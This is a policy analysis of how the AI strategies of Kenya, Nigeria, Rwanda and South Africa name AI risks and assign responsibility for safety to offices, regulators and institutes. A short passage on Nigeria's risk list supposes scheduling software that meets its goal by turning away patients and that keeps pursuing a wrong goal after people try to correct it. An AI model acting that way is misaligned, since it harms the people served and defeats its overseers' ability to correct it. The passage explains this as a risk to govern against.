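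The entry on cybersecurity is the most specific about how people misuse AI. The Government of Kenya mentions "sophisticated hacking" and automated phishing, in which software sends fraudulent messages to trick people into revealing passwords. It also says that deepfakes can spread false stories and weaken trust in the media and public institutions, and it admits that Kenya's rules on these problems still have gaps. This is the strategy's clearest account of a hazard that grows as AI becomes more capable, but the government presents the attacks as something criminals already do and does not discuss what they could do with better models.

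On global regulation, the government notes that AI "rapidly advances" and that countries struggle to understand its "evolving" risks. Its examples are bias, discrimination and surveillance, all of which were familiar well before the current generation of models. It gives no examples of hazards that have not yet appeared, though they would fit naturally here.

The Kenyan government discusses progress at the leading edge of AI most directly in its entry on competition. It warns that "the rapid advancement of AI capabilities" in countries such as the United States and China is outpacing development in Kenya. High prices, shortages and export controls could also keep Kenyan developers from getting the specialised chips they need. The danger described here is that Kenya will fall behind. The government does not consider that the same progress could make foreign systems more hazardous to Kenyans,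 whether or not Kenya builds a competitor.

The same gap appears on page 21, where the government proposes to protect Kenya from the "negative impacts of externally developed AI solutions" by building AI at home. That could work well against some harms. A health chatbot that Kenyan developers trained on local languages might give mothers better advice than an American one. But building AI at home would not stop a criminal abroad from using an American model to attack a Kenyan bank.

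### What the Kenyan strategy leaves out

The Kenyan strategy has no passage on loss of human control over an AI system, mass death, or the collapse of essential institutions. It also does not mention using AI to make biological or chemical weapons.

Several passages in Kenya's AI strategy relate to the danger of losing control of advanced AI but don't mention it. On page 26, the strategy describes AI systems as designed to make decisions "with minimal human intervention". It presents this as an ordinary feature, though the independence that makes an AI agent useful could also make it hard to correct. One of the guiding principles on page 63 is respect for "human autonomy and decision-making". This could support a rule that people must always be able to stop an AI system, but the strategy doesn't draw that conclusion, and the principle could equally support a patient's right to refuse a computer's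 advice.

Two passages also use the vocabulary of advanced AI, but with other meanings, and neither concerns danger. The definition of large language models on page 16 begins "Advanced AI models", but it covers small and outdated models as well as the most capable ones. On page 32, "a new frontier" refers to multimodality, the ability of one model to work with several kinds of material, such as text and images.

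Kenya's strategy mentions the Bletchley Declaration twice, so the government knew of the international debate. Governments issued the declaration at a summit in Britain in November 2023, and it is largely about highly capable general-purpose models, including their potential for catastrophic harm. The strategy cites it on page 34 as an example of countries working together on "the challenges and opportunities presented by AI technologies", and on page 37 to support identifying AI risks so that governments can base their policies on them.

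Both descriptions are accurate but leave out what kind of risk the declaration was about. A Kenyan official who knew the declaration only from the strategy would take it for a general call for good regulation. On page 37, the strategy also credits the summit with advancing AI safety institutes, and Kenya plans to set up its own. Other countries created these institutes largely to study advanced AI, but the strategy does not describe the hazards that led them to do so.

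### Nigeria's 25 risk factors

Nigeria's draft *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy, 2024) has a chapter called "Risks and Mitigation Strategies" on pages 45 to 52. All page numbers in this part refer to the draft, which may differ from the final text of September 2025.

An earlier passage, on page 23, reduces the assessment of AI risk to accuracy, bias, transparency and governance. Under accuracy, the ministry warns that errors could have "injurious consequences to individual humans and/or humanity at large". "Humanity at large" sounds like a reference to catastrophic risk, but the ministry gives no example and moves on to the trade-off between accuracy and bias. For instance, an employer who removes ethnicity from the data behind its hiring software may make the software fairer but its predictions worse. The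 passage cites source 41, which in the final text's reference list is an article on mitigating AI risk in the magazine of ACCA, a professional body for accountants.

The risk chapter relies mainly on consultants and surveys of executives. The ministry takes a set of "National-Level" risks in three categories from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. Economic risks include lost jobs and the loss of knowledge held by experienced staff. Ethical risks include a lack of values and "goal misalignment". Societal risks include damage to reputations and an "intelligence divide". The ministry adds a category for technical problems with the AI model itself.

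Goal misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what people intended, deserves more attention than the chapter gives it. A hospital might instruct its scheduling software to shorten the waiting list, and the software might reject new patients to do so. Staff would soon notice and change the instruction. People lose control when a system is capable enough to keep pursuing the wrong goal after they try to correct it. The ministry mentions goal misalignment without describing either case.

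The chapter covers technical failure better. Nigeria's Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy explains on page 45 that current systems are brittle, so small changes in the input can cause errors, and that a model becomes less reliable as the data it receives drift from its training data. An app trained to recognise cassava disease from dry-season photographs may fail in the rainy season. An attacker can also exploit brittleness, for example by slightly altering a forged document until the software accepts it. The Continental Strategy's list of risks leaves out these failures of reliability.

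A KPMG survey of executives adds concerns about data integrity, model accuracy and fairness, among others, to the list. McKinsey adds that AI's unintended consequences can affect whole societies. The World Economic Forum reports that chief risk officers, the executives who manage risk in large organisations, have warned that AI could cause substantial harm.

On page 47, the ministry combines all this in a chart, which it then expands into a list of 25 risk factors. Many of them, such as job displacement, economic inequality, privacy and misinformation, are also concerns for the Kenyan government. Others are business risks, including "Reputational risk" and "Unable to quantify ROI" (return on investment). Four relate to advanced AI: "Existential Risks", "AI Arms Race", "Goal alignment risk" and "Value alignment risk".

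The chapter explains none of the four. "AI Arms Race" could refer to armies buying autonomous weapons or to companies releasing models before testing them, and the remedies would differ. The ministry lists goals and values as separate alignment problems without saying how they differ. The phrase "Existential Risks" does not appear in the chapter's summaries of PwC, KPMG, McKinsey or the World Economic Forum, so a reader cannot tell where it came from or what the ministry meant by it.

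The next pages rate the factors for impact and probability and place them on a matrix. In principle this goes further than the Continental Strategy, which does not rank its risks. But the ministry credits the ratings only to the people who wrote the draft and does not explain how they reached them, so nobody can check a probability for existential risk or revise it when new evidence appears. The matrix also puts human extinction and an uncertain return on investment on the same scale of impact, which is hard to do meaningfully.

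### Risks to people and risks to the plan

On pages 50 to 52, the Nigerian draft turns from the risks of AI to the risks of carrying out the strategy. The ministry defines these as anything that could threaten the strategy's success, and gives each a rating and a list of remedies.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little funding | Medium | High | High |
| Too few skilled workers | Medium | High | High |
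| Ethical concerns | High | High | Extreme |
| Data security breaches | Medium | High | High |
| Slow adoption by companies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Rapid technological change | High | Medium | High |

Ethical concerns receive the only "extreme" rating. The ministry defines them as "public distrust in AI due to ethical issues like bias and privacy violations", so the risk is that people will lose confidence in AI and the strategy will fail. A box on page 40 similarly warns that the country may miss AI's benefits if Nigerians see it as discriminatory. Distrust and injustice are related, but reducing one does not always reduce the other. The remedies include ethical principles and clear regulation, which would help a job applicant rejected by biased software, and publicity campaigns to promote trust in AI, which would not.

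"Rapid technological change" is the closest entry to advanced AI. The ministry defines it as difficulty keeping up, and proposes monitoring trends, encouraging innovation and funding research. Monitoring could uncover new hazards as well as opportunities, but the ministry does not ask for a search for hazards. A separate plan for a study of the future, on page 41, is similarly limited, since the study's stated tasks are to examine how AI could widen inequality, which jobs it could replace and which groups would suffer most.

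None of the four factors that bear on advanced AI reappears in this table. The Nigerian draft therefore reaches step 4 of the scale by naming existential risk, but the ministry attaches no action to it. The Kenyan text doesn't mention catastrophe, but it gives officials more to act on because it includes a planned response to AI-assisted cyberattacks.

### The final Nigerian text

The final text appears to keep the draft's approach to risk. According to the OECD's policy database entry *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026), the published strategy's risk management framework covers economic, ethical, societal and technical risks. These correspond to the draft's four categories.

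The reference list supports the same conclusion. In the version that the Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation and Digital Economy published in September 2025, the sources for the draft's risk chapter are still numbered 66 to 72. They include PwC, KPMG, McKinsey, the World Economic Forum and the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The next and last entry is a data governance framework rather than a study of advanced AI.

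This evidence makes it likely that most of the chapter survived, but it doesn't show whether "Existential Risks" did, because an editor could have deleted that one label from a chart without changing the references. The draft is therefore the only firm evidence that a Nigerian government text names existential risk.

The list of contributors on pages 76 to 80 of the final text helps explain the emphasis on business and ethics. Many of the 151 entries are for academics, civil servants and employees of companies such as Microsoft, Google, Meta and Huawei. No organisation on the list has AI safety in its name. Several contributors work on machine learning at universities, and some may know AI safety well, but nobody appears to have been included to represent it.

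### Rwanda and South Africa

*Artificial Intelligence Background*, a web page on which Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation introduces the policy, acknowledges danger in general terms, which is step 1 of the scale. It describes the opportunities of AI as "inextricably connected with risks which require ethical principles and precautions". The reference to ethical principles suggests a concern with responsible AI, which is also part of the ministry's stated mission.

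The Kenyan strategy, in its review of other African plans on page 39, describes the Rwandan policy as a roadmap for gaining the benefits of AI and reducing its potential risks, but it does not name any of those risks. Neither description can show what the policy leaves out, because short summaries usually omit the details that would matter here.

The South African framework has one pillar on safety and security and another on human control. Both titles sound closer to advanced AI than anything in the Kenyan list of concerns, but we can't place a pillar on the scale from its title alone. "Safety and security" could refer to protecting AI systems from hackers, as in the African Union's definition, or to testing a model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it.

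"Human control" also has at least two possible meanings. It can mean that a person reviews important decisions, as when an official in Pretoria checks a computer's recommendation before stopping someone's social grant. This protects the claimant from errors and unfair treatment. It can also mean that people keep the power to correct or shut down a system that acts against their wishes, which guards against loss of control. A country can have the first without the second. For example, the official may be free to overrule the computer on every grant even though nobody in the department knows how to stop an AI agent running on its servers.

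A pillar on human control would reach step 4 only if the text described a failure of that control, and step 5 only if the text also included an action, such as requiring operators to test the shutdown procedure.

### Harms in common

The Kenyan strategy and the Nigerian draft name many of the same dangers. Both governments expect AI to replace jobs, and they worry about bias, privacy, cybersecurity, false information, the loss of skilled workers to richer countries, and the gap between people who benefit from AI and people who don't. Both texts also mention energy use, though in the Nigerian draft it leads mainly to plans for "green AI" projects and clean power (pp. 28, 39).

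The two governments explain some of these harms, such as job losses, differently. The Nigerian ministry cites a World Economic Forum forecast that 83 million jobs would disappear worldwide over five years and 69 million would appear, a net loss of 14 million (p. 37). It also worries that fear of unemployment will create resistance to AI. The Kenyan government emphasises young people already looking for work, and town hall participants asked it to consider a welfare system for workers who lose their jobs to AI (p. 48).

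Kenya's most distinctive concern is control over data, or data sovereignty. The government writes of "data colonialism", the idea that foreign companies take data from poorer countries much as colonial powers took raw materials. It is also concerned about invasive surveillance. Nigeria's 25 risk factors include neither. Kenya's concern about surveillance is in some tension with its choice of security as a priority sector for AI (p. 83). The government gives examples of how AI could help in health, education and farming but none for security, so a reader cannot tell whether the plans would involve the kind of surveillance that citizens fear.

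Nigeria's distinctive entries include existential risk, the arms race, the two alignment problems, "Loss of Human Connection" and "Dependence on AI". "Dependence on AI" resembles the worry about critical thinking that Kenyans raised at the town halls, but it is not among the Kenyan government's eight concerns.

The dangers shared by the Kenyan and Nigerian lists closely match the concerns of responsible AI, with cybersecurity as the main addition. Rwanda's stated aim of "responsible and inclusive" AI is therefore compatible with both lists, but such a general aim does not show that the three governments name the same harms.

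### How much the dates explain

Any omission of advanced AI is easier to excuse in Rwanda's policy than in the other national texts. The government approved the policy in April 2023, but one web version, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *The National AI Policy of Rwanda* (2022), is dated April 2022. If that date is right, officials had a text seven months before the release of ChatGPT, when few governments treated general-purpose models as a separate subject. That timing would explain a lack of detail on chatbots or deepfakes, but it would be a weaker reason for omitting loss of control, which researchers had discussed for many years.

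South Africa's framework appeared in August 2024, after the summits at Bletchley and in Seoul. It could have drawn on both, so any omission would need an explanation other than timing.

The way the two governments compiled their lists of dangers explains the difference between Kenya and Nigeria better than the dates do. Nigeria's draft names the larger dangers, although Kenya's strategy came out seven months later and mentions the Bletchley Declaration twice. The Nigerian ministry gathered risk factors from international sources and included nearly everything, from existential risk to an uncertain return on investment. The Kenyan government built its list largely from what people in Kenya said in interviews and meetings. This produced concerns clearly connected to people's lives, but nobody seems to have checked the list against the hazards that other governments were discussing.

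Kenya's government may also have had less reason to discuss the hazards of advanced AI because it was thinking mainly about what Kenyans will build. It wants developers to concentrate on small models and on models that run on phones and other local devices (p. 74), which raise few of those hazards. But Kenyans also use AI from abroad, and the strategy notes that American institutions produced 61 notable models in 2023 (p. 32).

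The assessment of AI's dangers in Nigeria's final strategy is older than the date on the cover suggests. The risk chapter's sources are no newer than June 2024, at least 15 months before the strategy was released.

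## Who is responsible for safety in Rwanda and Nigeria

A government that identifies AI risks must also decide who will write rules, check AI systems against them, stop systems that fail and answer to the people those systems harm. Rwanda's government divided this work between a new office in its ICT ministry and an existing regulator. Nigeria's ministry proposed an independent regulator and a group of ethics experts. By late 2026, neither country appeared to have a public body with a general power to take dangerous AI systems out of use.

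### Rwanda's Responsible AI Office

*The National AI Policy*, from Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, recommends in its summary that a Responsible AI Office be set up within the ministry during the policy's first year (p. 6). The office would coordinate the institutions that carry out the policy, promote responsible AI in government and business, and represent Rwanda abroad. It would also monitor, evaluate and publicize the policy.

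This mandate gives the office no power to inspect a system, demand documents or give orders to a company. Suppose a clinic in Huye found that its diagnostic software kept missing malaria. The office could invite the clinic, the health ministry and the supplier to a meeting, but it could not require the supplier to attend.

The office would also have the same officials drive the policy and evaluate it. According to *The National AI Policy* (2025), Rwanda's entry in the OECD's policy database, an evaluation was planned but had not yet taken place.

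Despite its name, the Responsible AI Office has little to do with the part of Rwanda's plan that concerns safety. The ministry sorts the plan's six priority areas into enablers, accelerators and a single "safeguard", the area on ethical guidelines. RURA, the utilities regulator, leads six of the seven activities in that area (numbered 67 to 73), and the ministry leads the other. The office leads none of them, and its own assignments include a yearly programme of AI meet-ups and tax relief for employers who retrain their staff.

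### RURA and the other agencies

RURA wrote Rwanda's ethical guidelines on AI, and the plan makes it responsible for spreading and updating them. Under the plan, RURA would also bring together regulators from other sectors, such as health or banking, to discuss versions of the guidelines for their own fields. It would also start regulatory sandbox projects, in which developers try out products under a regulator's supervision.

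The public's main channel is RURA's yearly consultation, where companies and citizens would tell the regulator how they use the guidelines and what problems they meet. RURA would revise the guidelines every three years in response. The consultation can improve the guidelines but can't settle complaints, so someone wrongly flagged for fraud by a faulty system could describe the experience there and still have no remedy. The ministry measures progress in this area by how many companies and government institutions use the guidelines, so RURA could meet its goals without any evidence that AI had become safer.

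Published accounts disagree about RURA's powers. iAfrica reports that the policy authorises it to act against systems that breach the ethical guidelines, but the ministry's summary mentions no such power. allAfrica reports that a different agency, the Rwanda Information Society Authority, has a central role in regulating AI, but its tasks in the plan mostly concern computing infrastructure. A foreign company relying on these accounts could easily misidentify its regulator.

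Several smaller roles complete the plan:

- The ministry is to add AI ethics to the duties of the digital offices in other ministries and agencies.
- A network of AI Ethics Officers is to promote the guidelines across government (p. 5).
- A Presidential Council on AI, made up of academics and business leaders, is to advise the government and companies (p. 4).
- The public procurement authority is to write guidelines for buying AI.

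The ethics officers would be closest to the systems that government uses. But an officer in a digital office might have to question a product that the same office had just launched. The plan doesn't give officers the right to block a product.

In Rwanda, the agency with the clearest legal powers is the National Cyber Security Authority, which enforces the 2021 data protection law. The *East African Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Outlook Report* (2026), by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi, explains that the law also covers organisations abroad that handle the data of people in Rwanda. They must register with the authority and get its permission to store personal data outside the country. The authority could therefore refuse to let a hospital keep patient records on an American company's servers abroad. The law would give it no comparable power over a warehouse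 robot that injured a worker without misusing anyone's data.

### What has happened since 2023

According to allAfrica, Victor Muvunyi, a senior technologist at the ministry, said in June 2024 that the ministry had set up an AI office. The office therefore seems to have existed within about 14 months of the policy's approval, but there is much less evidence of what it did. CIPIT's researchers reviewed public documents up to July 2026 and concluded that the documents did not yet show how far Rwanda's arrangements had worked in practice.

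Neither the ministry's summary nor CIPIT's chapter on Rwanda gives the office's staff numbers or budget. The chapter also doesn't mention a yearly consultation or revised guidelines. If the three years run from the policy's approval, the first revision was due in 2026. The New Times' *Govt to set up National Artificial Intelligence Agency* does give a figure for adoption funding: about 25 billion Rwandan francs in backing for the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, a programme to spread the use of AI.

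The government has also planned to bring AI into its main law on information and communication technology. The New Times' *Rwanda set to integrate AI into ICT legal framework* reports that officials wanted to avoid the delays of the existing law, which the government proposed in 2008 and lawmakers approved in 2016. That law still applied in July 2026.

Rwanda's most detailed new requirements came from its central bank. On 4 June 2026 the National Bank of Rwanda issued guidelines on AI for financial institutions, according to RegAlert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2026). Boards must decide how much risk they will accept and keep a list of their AI systems, and institutions must assess high-risk systems before using them. The central bank already supervised these institutions, so it could issue the guidelines without waiting for an AI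 law. It can now question a bank in Kigali about its credit-scoring software, but the AI policy names no equivalent supervisor for a hospital with equally risky software.

### The National AI Agency

On 8 June 2026, four days after the bank's guidelines, Rwanda's cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency. iAfrica reports that it takes over the duties of the ICT ministry's Responsible AI Office. The ICT minister, Paula Ingabire, said in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency* that AI work was spread across several institutions, none of which had a single mandate to lead it nationally. Her explanation suggests that the Responsible AI Office, which was meant to coordinate those institutions, had not managed to do so on the necessary scale.

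The agency's mandate includes ethics and safety, alongside research, skills, industry growth and the use of AI in government. But the five problems Ingabire said it would address were slow implementation, poor access to data, too little computing power, a shortage of talent and a lack of investment. None of these concerns harm from AI. She also contrasted the agency with the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, an existing body that works on governance and regulatory experiments. She said the agency would concentrate on putting AI to use.

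The first senior appointments followed the same priorities. On 27 October President Paul Kagame appointed three chief officers, for operations, for delivery, and for strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The operations chief, Olivier Twagirayezu, previously ran the AI Scaling Hub. None of the titles mentions safety, though any of the officers could have safety staff.

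Moses Mugisha, president of the Rwanda Law Student Forum, made the main criticism of this arrangement in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (November 2026). He argued that the agency's mandate seemed to favour promotion over enforcement and that its power to compel anyone was unclear. He noted that Rwanda is attracting work related to humanoid robots, and that dealers already sell cars with self-driving hardware that nobody has certified for local use. If a driver switched on the self-driving feature and hit a pedestrian, Rwandan law would not make clear who was liable. Mugisha wants an AI act that gives the agency enforcement powers and requires both developers and users of high-risk systems to assess risks continuously.

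He also offered the best defence of the government's approach. Officials who can't interpret a risk assessment can't enforce a law that requires one, so it made sense to train people before writing rules. He put the share of the policy devoted to skills at about 70 per cent, which looks too high. Only the first 21 of the plan's 73 activities are in the skills area, although other areas also include training. The argument doesn't depend on that figure, but it was a stronger reason to wait in 2023 than it is in 2026. After three years of training, officials may be able to recognise an unsafe robot, but they still need a law before they can order its owner to stop using it.

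### Nigeria's proposed regulator and ethics group

The Nigerian draft of August 2024 is more ambitious on paper. On page 42, the Federal Ministry of Communication, Innovation and Digital Economy proposes an independent "AI Governance Regulatory Body". It would oversee a set of national AI principles, ensure that organisations comply with ethical standards, mediate disputes, and review and rule on particular uses of AI.

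The proposal leaves the regulator's enforcement powers and independence unclear. If a bank in Kano used software that rejected most loan applications from widows, the regulator could review the software and find it unfair, but the draft does not specify whether the bank would have to obey, pay a fine or switch the system off. The proposal also does not cover who would appoint the regulator's members, who could dismiss them or where its money would come from. Independence depends largely on those details, because a regulator will find it hard to reject a minister's favourite project if the minister can cut its budget.

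Even the description of the body is unclear. The paragraph that makes it independent also calls it a "cross-functional AI governance group", a phrase that usually means a committee drawn from several departments.

The draft proposes an AI Ethics Expert Group (pages 39 and 40), which would bring together academics, companies, officials and civil society to guide the country's ethical principles for AI. The ministry also calls it the National AI Ethics Commission, which suggests a more permanent institution. The ministry expects the group both to give independent advice and to oversee the ethical development and use of AI. This oversight role overlaps with the regulator's. The draft has no rule for deciding between them if, for example, the group opposed face recognition in examination halls and the regulator allowed it.

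Nigeria's draft strategy assigns no role to chief risk officers in its chapters on governance and risk. It lists "CRO" among its acronyms but uses the term only when citing a survey of these executives (p. 47). Under these proposals, a Nigerian bank would not have to give its risk officer any duties for AI.

The implementation plan on page 44 of Nigeria's draft strategy should have assigned responsibilities, but it contains only headings for governance, milestones, monitoring and funding. The final strategy of September 2025 may have filled some of these gaps. The OECD says the ministry leads the strategy and describes NITDA, the national IT agency, as a key implementing body.

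Neither the regulator nor the ethics group seems to have been created. Digital Policy Alert says the government aims to establish the ethics group. The long contents list of NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story* (2026) covers training schemes, data centres, prizes and a feature film about AI, but has no entry for either body. A report meant to display achievements would probably have included them.

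### The ministry, NITDA and NCAIR

Existing institutions are responsible in the meantime. Nigeria's communications ministry sets direction, and NITDA, an agency under it, handles much of the practical regulation of government technology. NITDA includes NCAIR, the government's AI and robotics centre, which dates from November 2020 and is the designated body for AI research, training and governance.

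NITDA comes closest to checking AI systems before they are used. Digital Policy Alert reports that, under guidelines of February 2025, federal institutions need NITDA's approval to buy IT systems that include AI and cost 10 million naira or more. NITDA could therefore hold up a ministry's purchase of software for screening benefit claims. The rule doesn't cover private buyers, cheaper systems, or a civil servant who pastes confidential files into a free chatbot. Approval also doesn't necessarily mean that a system has been tested for safety, because an agency may look mainly at cost or at whether the system duplicates an existing one.

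The agency is also keen to use AI itself. Under its 18-month plan of March 2025, it aims to halve the time it spends processing documents and have 80 per cent of its staff use AI tools. Using the tools could make its officials better judges of them, but an agency committed to rapid adoption may also be slower to see reasons for refusing a product.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission, which enforces the 2023 data protection act, is the other body with legal powers. In 2025 it issued a directive that NCAIR's report presents as strengthening data governance for AI. The report also lists an AI governance programme for the commission from Microsoft and Data Science Nigeria, a training organisation. Such help can fill a shortage of expertise, but it also means that Microsoft, whose products the commission may have to investigate, has helped to teach its staff about AI.

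### The National AI Trust

Nigeria's cabinet, the Federal Executive Council, approved the National AI Trust in February 2025. The Trust is separate from the proposed regulator. Its members are to be ten AI experts and the ministers responsible for communications and for science. Its mandate is to raise money, guide the development of AI and provide oversight, with an emphasis on investment in important parts of the economy.

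The Trust's "oversight" role could include safety, but its other functions are advising and fundraising. It would also be a poor substitute for an independent regulator, because two ministers would be members and it would partly be overseeing their programmes.

Sources differ on whether the Trust has been set up, so it is safest to describe it as an approved body whose final form was still under discussion in June 2026. NCAIR listed it as established in April 2026. Two months later the minister, Bosun Tijani, was still presenting plans for it at a two-day meeting at Warwick Business School in London, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Bosun Tijani launches Nigeria's AI trust vision in London*. Digital Policy Alert's *National Artificial Intelligence Trust* records that the cabinet approved it in 2025 but gives its status after the London meeting as "under deliberation".

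At that meeting Tijani also argued that the Trust could help give Africa a voice in how AI develops worldwide, according to iAfrica. Such a voice would be useful in negotiations with foreign developers, but it would not give the Trust authority over what they release.

### The bills before the National Assembly

Several bills could give Nigerian regulators the powers over private companies that a strategy cannot.

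| Bill | What it would create or require | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| National Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Authority Bill | A separate authority to regulate AI | First reading in 2024, then combined with other bills |
| National AI Commission bill | A separate commission for AI | Under consideration in July 2026 |
| National Digital Economy and e-Governance Bill | Rules on AI within a wider digital law | Sources conflict; not yet law in July 2026 |
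| Amendment to the Nigeria Data Protection Act | Physical offices in Nigeria for social media platforms | Public hearing on 23 July 2026 |

The proposals for separate AI bodies have moved slowly. In December 2024, lawmakers combined the AI bills introduced since 2021 so they could go to a second reading together, according to IAPP's *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*. Another AI bill followed in 2025. Combining bills avoids creating rival regulators with the same job, but forces sponsors to agree on one design. An "authority" and a "commission" could have the same powers or very different ones, so the names alone don't show which would do more for safety.

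The e-governance bill seemed closest to becoming law, judging by the Senate committee chairman's account. The website of Nigeria's National Assembly has what appears to be a version of the bill, which includes a chapter on regulating AI and other emerging technologies. The part on AI, titled "Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence", starts with principles for developing AI. The preceding chapter covers cybersecurity and has a section on enforcement. Such a law could bring AI under binding rules sooner than a bill for a new regulator, which would need offices and staff first.

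Godwin Agaba Ochube strongly criticized the delay in a June 2026 opinion piece, republished as allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). He wrote that the data protection act covers what happens to data but not what complex AI systems do with it, and noted that the Nigeria Deposit Insurance Corporation had named algorithmic bias as a significant risk to financial stability. He slightly overstates the gap, since the act already gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions. But that right helps one applicant at a time, after the decision, while a regulator could examine the lender's software and protect every later applicant.

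*Nigeria's AI Ambitions vs. The Regulatory Void* (Abiola, 2026) describes a scam that would test any of these designs. In 2025 scammers added a clone of the influencer Martins Vincent Otse's voice to a real video of him and used it on Facebook to promote a scheme that supposedly paid up to $1,000 a month. They wanted people's personal information and savings. Responsibility is divided between the scammers, the platform and whoever supplied the voice-cloning tool. The police can pursue the scammers, but the draft strategy doesn't specify whether its regulator could order the platform to remove the video or the supplier to block such cloning.

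Nigeria already has some rules. NITDA checks federal purchases, and the data protection commission has issued its directive. The government can also argue that the strategy was meant to set direction before laws followed. But these measures do little about systems that private companies sell directly to Nigerians, which is where the deepfake case and many lending disputes arise.

### The two designs compared

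The table follows responsibility through both texts and adds what public bodies can already do under other rules.

| Task | Rwandan policy (summary) | Nigerian draft | Existing powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules | RURA writes and revises ethical guidelines | Ethics group guides the principles; regulator oversees them | Data laws in both countries; central bank guidelines in Rwanda |
| Check systems | RURA, through sandbox projects | Regulator | NITDA, for larger federal purchases in Nigeria |
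| Stop a system | Nobody | Regulator, if "enforcing" includes such orders | Data authorities, within their own laws |
| Answer to the public | RURA's yearly forum | Regulator mediates disputes | Complaints under data protection law |

An office inside a ministry is quicker to create because the minister can assign staff and a room without waiting for parliament. Rwanda apparently had its office in little more than a year, while the Nigerian government's own list of achievements still did not include its draft regulator 20 months after the proposal. Speed matters less, however, if the office can only coordinate, and Rwanda replaced its office before publishing any evidence of results.

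Nigeria's design offers more independence, at least in principle. Rwanda's ministry wants the country to become "Africa's AI Lab", so an official there who found a serious fault in a flagship project would have to report it to the people promoting the project. A separate regulator would be freer to object. Moving the work to Rwanda's new agency solves only part of this problem, because the agency will be responsible for both AI growth and safety.

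The difference in expertise is smaller than it looks. A ministry office can draw on specialists who are already building public systems, while a new regulator must compete with companies for the same people. Both countries could make it easier to find expertise by giving more work to existing regulators, as Rwanda did with banks. A central bank already knows how a lender can fail, so it only needs to learn about the AI that lenders use. This approach would work less well for general-purpose models, which no single sector's regulator covers.

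Neither design gives officials much power over foreign developers, who make the most capable models. Rwanda's data law applies to companies abroad, and its policy includes registration and a compliance audit for foreign cloud providers (p. 11). Nigeria's much larger market is an advantage, and NITDA can use government spending as leverage. The bill on local offices, sponsored by Senator Ned Nwoko, would add to that leverage, because an office gives a court somewhere to deliver an order and staff who must respond to it. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports strong support at the July hearing for making technology companies open offices in the country, partly to improve regulatory oversight.

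These powers concern data, purchases and company addresses. Suppose a developer in California released a model that could help criminals break into mobile-money systems. Officials in Kigali could restrict the transfer of personal data to the company, and officials in Abuja could refuse to buy the model. Neither could use those powers to make the developer hand over its safety tests or fix the model before criminals used it.

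## Who is responsible for safety in Kenya and South Africa

A government can test AI systems itself even if it cannot make foreign developers hand over their safety tests. Such testing is the main work of an AI safety institute. Kenya's 2025 strategy proposes an institute in one line of a table, and it is unclear whether work on it has begun. South Africa's government proposed one in a draft policy in April 2026, but the proposal lapsed when the government withdrew the draft. For now, older public bodies, such as the data protection authorities, hold the legal powers over AI in both countries.

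### Kenya's risk and safety institute

The Government of Kenya proposes the institute on page 78 of its strategy, in a table of governance projects. Project 5.2.3 reads, in full, "Develop a national AI risk and safety institute". It comes under an objective on "risk and safety frameworks", which the government labels "technical". The objective's other two projects are to write local ethical and safety standards and to apply them through conformity assessment, audits and technical rules. This grouping suggests that the institute would help set standards and check products against them. It could also study the most capable models, but the wording does not require that.

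The table has columns for objectives, projects, outcomes and indicators, but none for a lead agency, a cost or a deadline. The institute could therefore open as late as 2030, when the strategy ends, and still be on time. The strategy does not specify whether the institute would test only software that the state buys or also the chatbots that Kenyans use on their phones, or whether it could demand documents from companies. It also leaves open whether the institute would be part of the ministry, the standards bureau or a university, which would largely determine how freely it could criticise government projects.

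The government used the same four columns for its other projects, so it did not single out safety for vagueness. But it described some of those projects more precisely. For example, the investment table calls for training at least 1,000 potential investors and publicising at least 50 successful start-ups (p. 80).

The only indicator of progress on the safety objective is the number of policies and regulations on ethical and safety standards that Kenya adopts. The government could do well on this indicator without ever opening the institute. If the institute found a dangerous flaw in a popular medical chatbot and persuaded the supplier to fix it, the indicator would not change.

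Some people consulted for the strategy wanted more. Several interviewees asked for platforms to test AI and clear lines of responsibility for systems in use (p. 46). Online survey respondents expressed "strong demand for independent bodies" to oversee AI, evaluate projects and regularly assess their effects (p. 48). The institute is the project closest to what they asked for, but the line on page 78 does not make it independent.

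Kenya belongs to an international network of AI safety institutes, but a government can be a member before it has a laboratory or staff. Without firm evidence that Kenya's institute has opened, it is safest to describe it as still a proposal.

### The ministry, the regulators and the ombudsman

Kenya's ICT ministry has the largest role. It led the writing of the strategy and supplied seven of the eight members of the steering committee (p. 86). The eighth represented a programme of GIZ, Germany's development agency. The ministry would also house a new Data Governance Office, whose coordination committee would include an AI task force (p. 72). As in Rwanda, the officials who promote AI would therefore also write many of the rules for it.

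The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner has clearer legal powers. It enforces the Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers automated decisions about people (p. 42). If a clinic in Kisumu fed its patients' records into a chatbot without their consent, the commissioner could act against the clinic. If the same chatbot kept the records private but recommended a fatal dose of medicine, the harm would fall largely outside data protection law. The governance table lists no AI tasks for the commissioner.

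The Kenya Bureau of Standards released a draft code of practice on AI on 8 April 2024, nearly a year before the strategy. According to the strategy, the code would help organisations to develop and use AI responsibly once the bureau had finalised it and the government had gazetted it (p. 40). The bureau would be a natural choice to run the conformity assessments planned on page 78, since it already checks products against standards. However, the table does not name it, and the plan leaves unclear whether the bureau or the new institute would make the final decision on a safety standard.

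Kenya's government plans a mechanism for citizens to report concerns about AI. It suggests the Commission on Administrative Justice, the country's ombudsman, but only as an example (p. 81). The commission deals with the conduct of public bodies, so a student wrongly refused a government loan by software could reasonably turn to it, but a driver wrongly suspended by a private ride-hailing app would need to go elsewhere.

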